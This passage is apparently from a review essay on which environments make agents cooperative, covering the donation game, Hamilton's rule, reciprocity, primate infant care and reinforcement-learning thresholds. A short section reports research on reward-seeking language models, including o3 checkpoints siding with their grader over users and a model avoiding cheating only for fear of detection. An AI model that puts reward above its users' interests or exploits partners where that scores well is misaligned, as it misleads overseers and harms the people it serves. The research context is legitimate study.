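# Which Training Environments Make Agents Cooperative Rather Than Competitive

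## What a cooperative disposition is and how an environment can produce one

Cooperation is behaviour that benefits another individual, usually at some sacrifice to whoever performs it. Biologists study it in organisms from bacteria to apes, economists and psychologists in people, and computer scientists in programs that learn. All of them find that it varies widely, at least partly because of the conditions in which an animal's ancestors evolved, a person grew up or a program learned. A cooperative disposition is a stable tendency to make sacrifices that benefit others, and it carries over to new partners and situations. The question is which conditions produce one. Other conditions produce competition, or exploitation, which means gaining at the expense of a partner who cooperates.

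### The donation game

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly than if everyone cooperates. The donation game is about the simplest example. Two players each decide whether to help the other, without knowing the other's choice. A player who helps loses 1 point and gives the partner 3, while refusing changes neither player's score. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* explains the name with a story about two people who each produce a blood factor the other lacks. Donating blood harms the donor less than it helps the recipient.

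| | Partner helps | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Player helps | player 2, partner 2 | player −1, partner 3 |
| Player refuses | player 3, partner −1 | player 0, partner 0 |

If the partner helps, the player earns 3 by refusing and 2 by helping. If the partner refuses, the player earns 0 by refusing and −1 by helping. Refusing is better by 1 in both cases, because it saves the cost of helping and doesn't affect what the partner does. The partner can reason the same way, so two selfish players earn 0 each when they could have earned 2 each. As a pair, they earn 4 if both help, 2 if one does and 0 if neither does. Game theorists call refusal "defection" and class the donation game as a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-person social dilemma, whenever the benefit exceeds the cost and the cost exceeds zero.

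### Act, strategy and concern

An observer who sees a player help in one round learns very little about that player. The help may be only a cooperative act, done from habit, by accident or through misunderstanding the game. It may follow from a conditional strategy, a rule that bases each move on what the partner has done or might do later. Or the player may have a concern for the partner's welfare and value the partner's payoff for its own sake.

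Conditional strategies become possible when the same players meet repeatedly. The best known is tit-for-tat, which cooperates if the co-player (the other agent in the game) cooperated in the previous round and defects otherwise. Against a tit-for-tat player who opens by helping, a partner who never helps earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. A partner who always helps earns 2 a round, or 20 over ten rounds, so even a selfish partner does better by helping. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) describes such rules as four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last round: both cooperated, only the player did, only the co-player did, or neither did. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0) and unconditional cooperation is (1, 1, 1, 1). They differ only in the response to a co-player's defection,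 so an observer cannot tell a pair of tit-for-tat players from a pair of unconditional cooperators until someone defects.

Concern for others is harder to identify. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), a study of how language models treat one another, describes it as considering how one's actions might benefit or harm others "for their own sake". The paper notes that its tests detect only apparent concern, since a model that shares resources may be doing so to serve some larger goal.

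Different fields use different vocabulary, which has caused a fair amount of needless dispute. Kopp, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2024), in *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, count behaviour as prosocial if it is intentional, voluntary and benefits another, whatever the motive. Li, Déniz and colleagues (2025), in *Prosociality is centred on intentions, not outcomes*, would drop the requirement of a benefit, because a toddler who tries to console a crying adult is trying to help even if the adult goes on crying. Biologists use "altruism" differently. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, reserve the word for behaviour that lowers the actor's lifetime reproduction and raises the recipient's. If the recipient later returns a favour and the actor gains overall, the original favour counts as mutual benefit rather than altruism, however devoted the actor was.

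The simplest way to test whether an agent cooperates out of strategy or concern for others is to remove any prospect of a return, which matters only to the strategic agent. *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* points out that in a game of known length, early cooperation fits both an altruist and a player who is building a reputation. In the last round, however, a purely self-interested player has no reason to help. An experimenter can also remove the prospect of a return by hiding the act from everyone who might return the favor.

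A second kind of test keeps the action and changes its effect. Tennie, Jensen and Call (2016), in *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*, let chimpanzees release a box of food. For one group, the release helped a partner to eat, and for another, the same movement prevented the partner from eating. The chimpanzees took part regardless of the effect. If the experimenters had run only the helpful version, they would have recorded a good deal of apparent helping. Experimenters can also change the partner. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, note that an agent that helps a copy of itself out of concern should keep helping when the copy's interests oppose its own, while an agent that helps because the two share goals should stop. Each of these designs depends on an assumption about what the change leaves unaffected, so Perrault and Wilder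 recommend combining several.

People can cooperate for strategic reasons without being concerned for others. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games*, had 278 subjects, mainly students in the Boston area, play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 7/8 chance of another round after each one. To introduce mistakes, the computer reversed one in eight intended moves. The benefit of cooperation ranged across groups from 1.5 to 4 times its cost. Afterwards, each subject played a dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. Generosity in the dictator game was associated with cooperation in the repeated game only when the benefit was 1.5 times the cost. At that ratio, constant defection was the only equilibrium (the only pattern of play from which no one gains by departing alone). When self-interest could support cooperation,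 generous subjects cooperated no more than selfish ones. Most subjects also said that they had cooperated mainly to earn more in the long run. The dictator game is only one measure of concern, and a rather artificial one, but the result suggests that a high rate of cooperation may not indicate kindness.

Some apparent cooperation may also be confusion about the rules. Much of the evidence on people comes from public goods games, a group version of the same dilemma in which members pay into a pot that the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. If people pay in even when their partners are computers, which cannot benefit, then concern for others is a poor explanation. Wang and colleagues reported that only 2.5 to 4 per cent of their subjects misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, reply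 that 74 per cent of the subjects in one of those experiments got a different comprehension question wrong after passing a quiz on the rules. Confusion could also help explain why contributions typically fall over time. Disappointed cooperators could be retaliating, or players could be slowly learning which choices earn them more. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated the two explanations by controlling whether players saw their groupmates' decisions or their own earnings, and concluded that learning matters more.

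### Three tests of robustness

Cooperation is robust if it transfers to new settings, withstands exploiters and outlasts the incentive that produced it. An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another.

To test for transfer, the experimenter changes the partner or the task. Dreber and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who gave more in the dictator game also gave more to charity, and were more likely to return money that reached them in a misaddressed envelope months or years later. This is transfer to quite different situations, although giving in the dictator game failed to predict play in most of Dreber and colleagues' own repeated games.

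To test resistance to exploitation, the experimenter pairs the agent with a partner who always defects. Over ten rounds of the donation game, an unconditional cooperator loses 10 and gives the defector 30, while a tit-for-tat player loses 1 and gives the defector 3. Unconditional cooperation is therefore unlikely to be robust, because it raises the payoffs of the agents that will displace it.

To test whether a cooperative disposition persists, an experimenter can remove the incentive to cooperate and see whether cooperation continues. In *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Arechar, Kouchaki and Rand (2018) had people play one set of games in which another round was likely and one set in which it was unlikely. Players mostly cooperated in the long games and defected in the short ones, whichever set came first. Those who moved from long games to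 short ones cooperated more at first out of habit, but the difference faded. Tit-for-tat also depends on repeated meetings, because a selfish player has no reason to follow it once they stop. Robust cooperation probably needs both some concern for the partner and some readiness to withhold help, and how often one environment produces both is an open question.

### How selection, learning and training shape an agent

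Over generations, natural selection makes heritable traits more common when their carriers leave more offspring than others do. Learning within a life changes a single individual, who repeats what has worked and drops what has not, or copies someone who seems to be doing well. In engineering, reinforcement learning changes an artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values called weights. The network acts, a scoring rule assigns a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

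There is a precise sense in which these processes resemble one another. Take a large population in which a share *x* of the members always help and the rest never do, and let them meet at random to play the donation game. A helper earns 3*x* − 1 on average, a defector earns 3*x*, and the average over everyone is 2*x*. The replicator equation, the standard model of selection among strategies, has each type grow in proportion to its share and to the gap between its own payoff and the average:

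d*x*/d*t* = *x*[(3*x* − 1) − 2*x*] = −*x*(1 − *x*)

The right-hand side is negative for every mixture of the two types, so the share of helpers shrinks towards zero and the average payoff falls with it. Now let *x* be the probability that a single learning agent helps, and suppose the agent follows a simple rule that makes an action more probable according to the reward it brings. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) sets out a 1997 result by the economists Börgers and Sarin that the same equation then describes how *x* changes as the learning steps become very small. The equation can therefore describe either reproduction in a population or updates to an agent's policy. In both cases, selfish improvement leads to mutual defection unless something in the environment changes the payoffs or decides who meets whom.

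The resemblance between learning and selection has limits. Selection copies genes into new bodies, with mutations, and many variants compete at once, whereas an agent learning from its own experience adjusts a single set of habits and finds out only about the actions it tries. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed learners that keep an estimate of each action's value and choose at random some fraction of the time. In the one-shot donation game with these payoffs, if that fraction is below about 42 per cent, learners with sufficiently optimistic starting estimates settle into helping more than half the time, although defecting would give them a higher payoff at every moment, because they have explored too little to correct their estimates. The replicator equation has no such resting point, and this kind of cooperation disappears when the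 learners explore more.

Another limit is that what counts as success differs between evolution, people and networks. In evolution it is reproduction, and West and colleagues stress that a gene spreads by doing well relative to the whole breeding population, not relative to its carrier's neighbours. Relatives carry copies of the same genes, so helping a sister can also spread the helper's genes. A person's rewards include food, money and approval. A network's reward is whatever the designer decides to score. An agent that learns only from its own score has no equivalent of a relative, whose success would count towards its own. A designer can instead reward every agent for the group's total result, which is called shared reward.

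Selection, human learning and network training also work at different speeds. Selection needs generations, a person can change course within a ninety-minute experiment, and a network may go through thousands of updates in a day. A person goes on learning after the incentive disappears, but a network will behave as before if its weights no longer change, so a fair test of whether its disposition persists has to resume training under a different reward. Language models also have a different starting point, because they learn from an enormous body of human writing before any reinforcement begins. Perrault and Wilder suggest that a model might pick up a regard for others from that writing.

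None of these processes acts on motives directly. Li and colleagues observe that natural selection operates on what happens, not on what anyone intended, and a reward computed from behaviour has the same limitation. If real concern and a calculating strategy lead to the same conduct in every situation that arises, there is no basis for selection or training to favour either. Selection and training can still produce a motive indirectly. The biologist George Price showed in 1970 that selection changes the average of any heritable trait according to how the trait covaries with reproductive success, whether or not the trait causes that success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies his equation to the later training of language models, where traits that the reward never targeted can spread alongside those that it did. An environment could produce real concern in this way if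 the agents that have it also tend to do well. The psychologist Michael Tomasello has proposed a similar history for humans. *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans and Other Great Apes* summarises his account, in which early humans came to depend on each other for food and childcare, and more cooperative motives and emotions followed.

### Six features of an environment

The evidence on animals, people and artificial agents varies six features of the environment, though seldom all of them in one study.

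- Shared fate: two people in a leaking boat both bail, because neither reaches the shore unless the other does. (The degree to which one individual's success depends on another's is their interdependence.)
- Repeated meetings: a shopkeeper who will see the same customers next week has a reason to give correct change that a trader passing through town does not have.
- Partner choice: a flatmate who never washes up may have to look for a new flat when the lease ends.
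- Scale of competition: two sales staff who compete for the one bonus in their office have less reason to share a lead than two whose office competes with another branch.
- Variety of partners: a child who has only ever played with one brother knows how to get along with that brother, while a child in a busy playground has to get along with all sorts.
- Visibility of conduct: a walker who finds a wallet on a crowded street has witnesses, and one who finds it on an empty path does not.

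These features tend to occur together in everyday life. In a small fishing village, the same families meet daily, crew each other's boats, know who cheated whom, and can refuse to sail with a cheat. If the villagers are unusually helpful, an observer can't tell from this village alone which of those facts made them so, or whether they would be as helpful to a stranger in a city.

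## Theory: when selection and learning favour caring about others

Unlike an observer in the fishing village, a theorist can add one feature of the environment at a time. In the plain donation game, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, refusing always gives a higher payoff than helping, so the helpers disappear. Biologists know of at least four changes to the game that can reverse this. Each introduces a quantity between 0 and 1, and helping becomes advantageous once that quantity exceeds one third.

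### Four thresholds

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping relatives can spread. Suppose a rare gene makes its carriers give up 1 offspring so that a relative has 3 more. The chance that the relative also carries the gene is about equal to their relatedness, *r*, which is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. The relative's 3 extra offspring therefore count as 3*r* against the 1 given up, so the gene spreads if *r* is above one third, as it is for full siblings but not for half-siblings. For any cost *c* and benefit *b*, the condition is *rb* > *c*, which biologists call Hamilton's rule.

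When players meet repeatedly, the return for helping comes from the partner. Let *w* be the chance that another round follows this one, and let the partner play tit-for-tat. A player who refuses to help now saves 1, but loses the partner's help, worth 3, if there is a next round. Helping is therefore better when 3*w* is greater than 1. Totals over the whole relationship give the same threshold, because a player who always helps earns an average total of 2/(1 − *w*), a player who always refuses earns 3 once, and the two are equal when *w* is one third.

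Gilbert Roberts (2005), in *Cooperation through interdependence*, considered animals that have a stake in each other's success. A bird that feeds in a pair may be safer because its companion also watches for hawks, so the bird benefits from whatever keeps its companion alive. Suppose a helper gives up 1 unit so that its partner gains 3, and each unit the partner gains brings the helper *s* units. The helper gets back 3*s*, so it gains overall when *s* is above one third. *Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence* (Aktipis, Cronk and colleagues, 2018) reviews the wider research on this kind of interdependence.

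A change in who meets whom can have the same effect. Suppose each player meets its own type with probability *a* and otherwise meets a random member of the population, in which a share *x* are helpers. A helper then receives help with probability *a* + (1 − *a*)*x*, and a refuser with probability (1 − *a*)*x*. The difference is *a*, however common helpers are, so a helper earns 3*a* − 1 more than a refuser. The replicator equation becomes

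d*x*/d*t* = (3*a* − 1)*x*(1 − *x*)

and the share of helpers grows whenever *a* is above one third. Biologists call this pairing of like with like assortment.

| Mechanism | What must exceed one third | Where the return comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | chance that the relative carries the same rare gene | the relative's extra offspring |
| Repeated meetings | chance of another round | the partner's later help |
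| Stake | share of the partner's gain that reaches the helper | the partner's own success |
| Assortment | extra chance of meeting one's own type | other helpers |

The thresholds agree because the helper always gives up 1 for a return of 3 times some fraction. They also all rest on the assumption that losses and gains add up. If two helpers together achieve more than twice what one achieves alone, as hunters of large prey may, the threshold can depend on how common helpers already are.

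### Help with and without a return

The behaviour that evolves differs greatly despite the common threshold. A player with a stake of one half gains half of whatever its partner gains, on top of its own score. It gets 3 from mutual help and 2.5 from refusing a partner who helps. If the partner refuses, it gets 0.5 from helping and 0 from refusing. Helping is better by half a point in both cases, so the player has no reason to keep track of what the partner did last time. The same holds for help between full siblings, which benefits the gene even if the sibling never helps in return.

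If the chance of another round is one half, with no stake and no kinship, helping is the best response to tit-for-tat and refusing is the best response to a partner who never helps. Selection here can support a rule that responds to the partner, but it gives no advantage to kindness towards someone who will never reciprocate.

Conditional play also does poorly when it is rare. When the chance of another round is one half, two tit-for-tat players earn 4 each on average, but a tit-for-tat player who meets a constant refuser loses 1. Tit-for-tat then does better than refusal only if more than half the population already plays it. When the chance of another round is nine in ten, more than one in eighteen must play it. Mutual refusal remains stable in both cases. A gene for helping full siblings avoids this problem because, even when it is rare in the population, it is common among its carriers'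 siblings.

These differences matter for robustness. An animal that has evolved to help whoever lives beside it will probably also help an unrelated newcomer. This is a kind of transfer, but a cheat can exploit it. A tit-for-tat player limits its losses to one round. Stakes have a further weakness when several individuals share them, because each has a reason to want the companion saved but may prefer that another do it. Suppose two birds each have a stake of one half in a third. Either gains 0.5 by helping if the other would not. But if the other will help anyway and one helper is enough, a bird gets 1.5 by staying out.

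### Competition among neighbours

Many animals and microbes live near where they were born, so their neighbours tend to be relatives. Hamilton thought this alone might favour indiscriminate help, even without the ability to recognise kin. Peter Taylor's *Altruism in viscous populations* (1992) showed why it may not.

Taylor imagined infinitely many islands, each with room for a fixed number of breeding adults. Some of the young stay and the rest move to other islands, and all compete for the places left when adults die. Suppose an adult gives up 1 offspring so that a neighbour, related to it by *r*, has 3 more. The island now produces 2 extra young, but there are no extra places, so 2 other young must lose theirs.

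Some of the losers are the helper's relatives. For an extra youngster to displace one of them, both have to stay at home. But two adult neighbours are related only if both of them stayed at home, so the same two events determine how closely related neighbours are and how often the extra young displace kin. On average, the losers are related to the helper by exactly *r*. The full account is then

3*r* − 1 − 2*r* = *r* − 1

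which is negative unless the neighbours are clones. If the young travel less, *r* rises, but the loss from competition rises with it. *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* describes the cancellation as a surprising result that prompted a great deal of research into what might break it.

The cancellation is exact only under Taylor's assumptions. The exception in that paper is dispersal that depends on crowding. If more of the young leave a crowded island, the extra young that helping produces compete elsewhere, against strangers. Relatives that move as a group can also stay together and compete with outsiders. A simple calculation shows how much the scale of competition matters. If full siblings help one another and a fraction *f* of the young that lose their places are the helper's siblings, while the rest are unrelated, the gain from helping is 3/2 −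 1 − *f*. Selection therefore favours helping only if *f* is below one half. Experiments on bacteria and hens have tested the effect of the scale of competition.

Competition from outside the group can have the opposite effect. *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions* models an environment in which competition reduces what non-helpers gain from interacting with one another, leaving them so badly off that helping spreads. Its example is African wild dogs, which hunt and breed in groups. A larger group improves each dog's prospects more where competitors are dense. Harsh competition can therefore favour cooperation or destroy it, depending partly on whether the rivals are inside the group.

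### Generosity under uncertainty

So far, each player has in effect known what kind of meeting it was in. People often don't know this, and they are generous even in meetings that look like one-offs. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of tipping at a restaurant abroad, in a place the diner never plans to visit again. The waiter isn't a relative and nobody the diner knows is around, so kinship, reciprocity and reputation all seem irrelevant.

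Andrew Delton and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot encounters*, argued that generosity in one-shot encounters is a by-product of selection for reciprocity. They simulated populations in which some pairs met once and others repeatedly. The agents saw only an unreliable cue to which kind of meeting they were in, and their willingness to cooperate given that cue evolved. Agents came to cooperate quite often even when the cue suggested they would meet only once.

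A player loses far more by refusing to help a long-term partner than by helping one it will never meet again. In the donation game with a partner who plays tit-for-tat, helping in a one-shot meeting earns 1 less than refusing. If the relationship would last ten rounds on average, always helping earns 20 and always refusing earns 3, a difference of 17. Helping is therefore the better bet whenever the chance of a lasting relationship is above one in eighteen, so a player who is 90 per cent sure that it will never see the partner again should still help.

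This calculation assumes that the partner reciprocates. Matthew Zefferman challenged that assumption in *Direct reciprocity under uncertainty does not explain one-shot cooperation* (2014). Repeated games have many stable outcomes, including mutual refusal, and a generous first move loses 1 in a population that has settled on refusal. Zefferman argued that selection would favour learning the local norm over automatic cooperation. His objection limits Delton and colleagues' result to populations in which reciprocators are already common. Even there, the model's agents help strangers without caring about their welfare, and would refuse if they were certain that the interaction would not be repeated.

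### Habit and deliberation

In *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*, Adam Bear and David Rand (2016) modelled agents that could either act on intuition or deliberate. Intuition gave the same response in every meeting. Deliberating let an agent find out whether a meeting was repeated and respond accordingly, but it reduced the agent's payoff by an amount that varied at random from one meeting to the next. In a repeated meeting, both players gained if both cooperated, and otherwise neither gained anything. This was a simplified way to represent reciprocators, who stop helping those who refuse to help.

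Two kinds of agent evolved. Where repeated meetings were rare, agents refused to help by intuition and never deliberated. Where repeated meetings were common enough, agents helped by intuition, but when deliberating took little from their payoff, they deliberated and refused if the meeting was a one-off. With the payoffs of the donation game and half of all meetings repeated, deliberation saves an intuitive helper 1 in half of its meetings, an average of 0.5 per meeting. If deliberating takes more than 0.5 from its payoff, the agent does better to skip it and help even in one-off meetings. Bear and Rand found no stable population in which deliberation made agents more cooperative.

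Stephan Jagau and Matthijs van Veelen (2017), in *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation in cooperation*, replied that this depends on how the costs of deliberation vary. With other cost distributions, selection can also produce agents that refuse by intuition and cooperate after thinking. In the donation game, for example, suppose a quarter of meetings are repeated, and thinking costs 0.1 nine times in ten and a prohibitive amount otherwise. In a population that refuses by default and thinks whenever the cost is 0.1, an agent that thinks gains 2 if the meeting is repeated and its partner has also thought. This gain averages 0.45, well above the cost of 0.1. An agent that helped without thinking would gain the same 0.45 but lose 0.75 on the one-off meetings, so refusal by default is stable.

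Frequent repeated meetings can thus build a habit of helping, but theory alone doesn't settle whether people's first impulse is the kinder one. *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* reports that assortment also supports this habit. A plausible reason is that an agent surrounded by its own type gains less from checking whether it could safely refuse to help. In the donation game with assortment *a*, the gain from refusing falls from 1 to 1 − 3*a*, reaching zero when *a* is one third.

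### Preferences that others can or cannot see

In economists' models, evolution shapes what agents want, and the agents then choose how to act. An agent might want money, equality or a partner's happiness, but only its material payoff determines how many offspring it has. Selection can therefore favour an agent that doesn't aim at its own payoff, provided its preferences change how others treat it.

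Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, allowed every possible preference over the outcomes of a two-person game and asked which outcomes survive. Players met at random, and each had some chance of seeing the other's preferences. If preferences are always visible, a stable outcome has to be efficient, meaning that no other way of playing would give the population a higher average payoff. When players never see each other's preferences, a stable outcome has to be an equilibrium of the material game. In the donation game, the stable outcome is therefore mutual help when preferences are visible and mutual refusal when they are not.

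Visibility matters because players who can see each other's preferences can choose whom to help. Suppose a few newcomers join a population of refusers. The newcomers want to help anyone who shares their preferences and refuse everyone else, and each player sees the other's preferences with probability *p*. Newcomers get 0 against refusers, as refusers do against each other. When two newcomers meet, each loses 1 with probability *p* by helping and gains 3 with probability *p* from being helped, an average gain of 2*p*, so newcomers can spread even when *p* is small. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed more generally that inefficient outcomes that are stable when preferences are completely hidden can become unstable if there is any chance of seeing them.

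The model's weak point is its assumption that players can see each other's preferences. In real life, people see smiles, promises and past conduct, which a selfish agent can imitate. An impostor who passes for a conditional helper and then refuses to help earns 3, while an honest conditional helper earns 2, so the result depends on signals that are hard to fake.

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked what happens if preferences are invisible but like tends to meet like. They found that selection favours agents who give some weight to their own payoff and some to the question of what would happen if everyone acted as they do. Write π(*x*, *y*) for the material payoff to a player who does *x* when the partner does *y*. Such an agent maximises

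(1 − κ) π(*x*, *y*) + κ π(*x*, *x*)

where κ, the degree of morality, runs from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for one who cares only about doing what would be best if everyone did it. The stable degree of morality equals the degree of assortment. In the donation game, helping costs the agent 1 in the first term and gains it 2 in the second, so it helps if 2κ exceeds 1 − κ. That happens once κ passes one third, the threshold at which assortment favoured helping directly.

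Such agents behave morally without caring about their partners in particular. In the donation game they act just like altruists who place a weight of more than one third on the partner's payoff, but the two can act differently in other games. Suppose two people can lift a fallen tree only if both try. Each gains 2 if they lift it, and one who tries alone loses 1. An agent with κ above one third will try even if it expects the other not to, whereas an altruist with that expectation has no reason to try, since that would help nobody.

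Alger and Weibull take the degree of assortment as given. Agents cannot choose each other by preferences they cannot observe, so the most likely sources of assortment are kinship, living close together and copying neighbours. Each of these can also make similar agents compete with one another, in which case Taylor's cancellation could undermine Alger and Weibull's result too.

### Patience in learning agents

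Self-interested learning agents can sustain cooperation without being related if they give enough weight to future rewards. Reinforcement learning usually sets this weight with a discount factor, γ, which makes a reward one step later count for γ times as much as a reward now. Geng and colleagues worked out how large γ has to be for cooperation to last. They count a set of rules as stable under learning if, in every situation the agents can distinguish, the action each rule prescribes yields strictly more long-run reward than any alternative.

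They applied it to the repeated donation game, with agents who remember one round. If both agents help until one refuses, and then refuse forever, the pair is stable when the discount factor γ exceeds *c*/*b*. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, this threshold is again one third, because the discount factor replaces the chance of another round. A rule called win-stay, lose-shift helps after rounds in which both players did the same thing and refuses otherwise. It needs γ above *c*/(*b* − *c*), or one half here, because it punishes a refusal for only one round. Geng and colleagues found that random exploration disrupts it far less than it disrupts permanent punishment. In simulations with a benefit of 5 and a discount factor of 0.999, agents that began by always refusing learned it reliably.

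Tit-for-tat fails the criterion. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one refuses by mistake. If the other retaliates, they take turns refusing, and the retaliator earns 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on. If it forgives, it earns 2 in every round. Forgiving earns more whenever γ is above one third, so a patient learner drifts from tit-for-tat towards unconditional help. Below one third, refusing earns more from the start. Mutual unconditional help is not stable either, because a learner facing an unconditional helper soon finds that it can refuse without being punished.

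Unconditional help can be stable if the environment changes depending on whether the agents help. In another of the models, any refusal moves the pair into a poorer state where help is worth less, and only mutual help restores the richer one. Helping in both states is stable if γ exceeds the cost divided by the difference between the two benefits. With benefits of 5 and 2 and a cost of 1, this threshold is again one third. The agents don't need to remember each other's past actions, because the state reflects them.

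Reputation can similarly support cooperation in a large population. If agents see another agent's reputation with probability *q*, and otherwise assume a good one, helping those in good standing is stable when γ*q* exceeds *c*/*b*. The less often reputations are visible, the more patient agents must be. Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups, since each member has less influence on the shared environment. At the values that Geng and colleagues simulated, their formula allows cooperation in groups of three or four but not five.

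These conditions show where cooperation can last, but not whether learners will reach it. In the repeated game, mutual refusal is also stable, and agents escape it only by chance. When both outcomes are stable, learning from small batches of experience speeds up the escape by making the agents' estimates noisier. The agents also cooperate only out of self-interest, so if the meetings stopped and learning continued, nothing in the model would keep them helping.

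### How traits spread in training

The models above explain why a rewarded behaviour survives, and training also changes traits that nobody rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* derives how much. Let *s* score how strongly a response shows some trait, and let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies the probability of that response. The average level of the trait then changes by

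Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*) + E[ω Δ*s*]

The first term is the covariance between a response showing the trait and that response becoming more probable. The second term accounts for changes in the score of the same response, and it is zero for any trait that an observer can identify from the text alone.

Suppose a model gives four equally likely replies, and a training step multiplies the probability of the two well-rewarded replies by 1.2 and that of the other two by 0.8. If both well-rewarded replies are considerate and the others are not, the share of considerate replies rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If one reply in each pair is considerate, the share stays at 50 per cent. Price's result implies that considerate replies become more common if consideration is correlated with reward, even if something else about the replies earned it. Helping spreads in the same way among relatives, because carriers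 of a gene for helping also tend to receive help.

The equation held up in simulation and in a small language model. The simulation had 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, and a trait that never entered the reward. The trait rose when it correlated positively with the rewarded quality and fell when the correlation was negative. A trait that no action displayed could not spread. The language model, which had half a billion parameters, learned multiple-choice arithmetic from prompts that contained a user's suggested answer, and only correct answers earned reward. Sums of the covariance term closely tracked the change in how strongly incorrect suggestions swayed the model.

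This success is less impressive than it sounds, because the equation is an identity that follows from the definitions. Anyone who uses it must already know how the training step changed the probabilities, so they can't use it to predict which environments will make concern for others go together with reward.

A team from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, led by Teun van der Weij, introduced a framework called trait selection decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The framework measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. One prediction is that, with the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

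To see roughly why, suppose a training run has 10,000 updates. If they all happen in one environment, a habit that works only there can benefit from all of them. It soon earns as much reward as any general strategy could, so the general strategy stops becoming more common. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local habit benefits from only 100, while a strategy that works everywhere still benefits from all 10,000. The general strategy then keeps its advantage for longer and has time to become common, even if it starts out rare. The argument requires that the model sometimes uses the general strategy at the start, that this strategy earns more than the untrained habits, and that practice in one environment carries over to the others.

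Concern for one's partners could be such a strategy if most environments rewarded helping, but so could seeking reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a reward-seeking model as one that "actively reasons about what would lead to high reward" and acts on the answer. Meinke, a co-author of the framework, points out that such a model may behave exactly as intended. It might decline to cheat on a programming test, for example, because it expects the grader to notice. Likewise, a reward-seeker would help its partners wherever helping scored well. If even a few environments rewarded exploitation, it would exploit its partners there and get more reward than an agent that cared about them. Varied training therefore favours general strategies, and which one it favours depends on what all the environments reward.

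The evidence that training produces reward-seekers is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader favoured one thing and its users or another authority something else. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and the effect did not appear. A direct test of the prediction would vary the number of training environments while holding total training fixed, and neither experiment did this.

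## Comparisons between species: shared infant care and joint foraging

In theory, animals with a stake in each other's success should help without waiting for a return. We can check this by comparing species, because members of some species depend on one another far more than members of others. The difference is clearest in how they raise their young. A chimpanzee mother cares for her infant almost alone, and for at least the first six months she resists anyone who tries to take it. Marmosets and tamarins, small American monkeys called callitrichids, share infant care. A mother can have twins twice a year because her mate, her older offspring and sometimes unrelated group members carry the infants and later feed them.

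Biologists call care by anyone other than the mother, including the father, allomaternal care. Cooperative breeding is a narrower term, meaning that individuals other than the parents regularly help raise the young. Humans and callitrichids are the only primates that fully meet this definition.

### From shared care to unprompted help

The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy argued that shared infant care made humans unusually attentive to one another. *Cooperative Breeding and Human Cognitive Evolution* (Burkart, Hrdy and van Schaik, 2009) extended this argument to other animals as the cooperative breeding hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, when a mother needs help to raise her young, her infants do best if the other group members tolerate each other at close quarters, keep track of who is carrying whom, and offer food before an infant has to beg. Selection therefore favours carers with an impulse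 to help, which extends to adults as well as infants. The result is proactive prosociality, helping another without being asked or pressed and without immediate gain.

Shared care also puts new demands on infants. A human mother who has help can have children closer together, so each child competes with siblings for her attention and that of less familiar adults. Infants who can read adults' moods and engage their interest get more care. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera, 2017) lists several things human infants do that infant apes do not, such as smiling at people from a distance and pointing at something merely to share their interest in it.

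Great apes understand some of what others see and intend, but they use this understanding mainly when competing. Burkart, Hrdy and van Schaik propose that human ancestors had a similar understanding, which marmosets lack, and that taking up shared infant care added a cooperative motive like that of marmosets and other callitrichids. They argue that chimpanzees lack this motive, and that having both allowed human ancestors to share goals and attention, after which teaching and language followed.

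Everyday behaviour gives the hypothesis some support. Callitrichid helpers call infants over and offer them prized food. Chimpanzee mothers seldom offer food. When they do, the infant has usually begged first, and the food is often a husk or other scrap. But animals can share food for many reasons, including to quiet a persistent beggar, so testing the hypothesis requires an experiment that separates these reasons.

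### The group service test

Experiments on helping in animals have often produced conflicting results, partly because small changes in procedure affect the outcome. Some experimenters used tokens and others used food, and some chose pairs that were especially likely to cooperate. In *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014) instead gave the same test to 24 groups from 15 primate species, including lemurs, monkeys, apes and kindergarten children.

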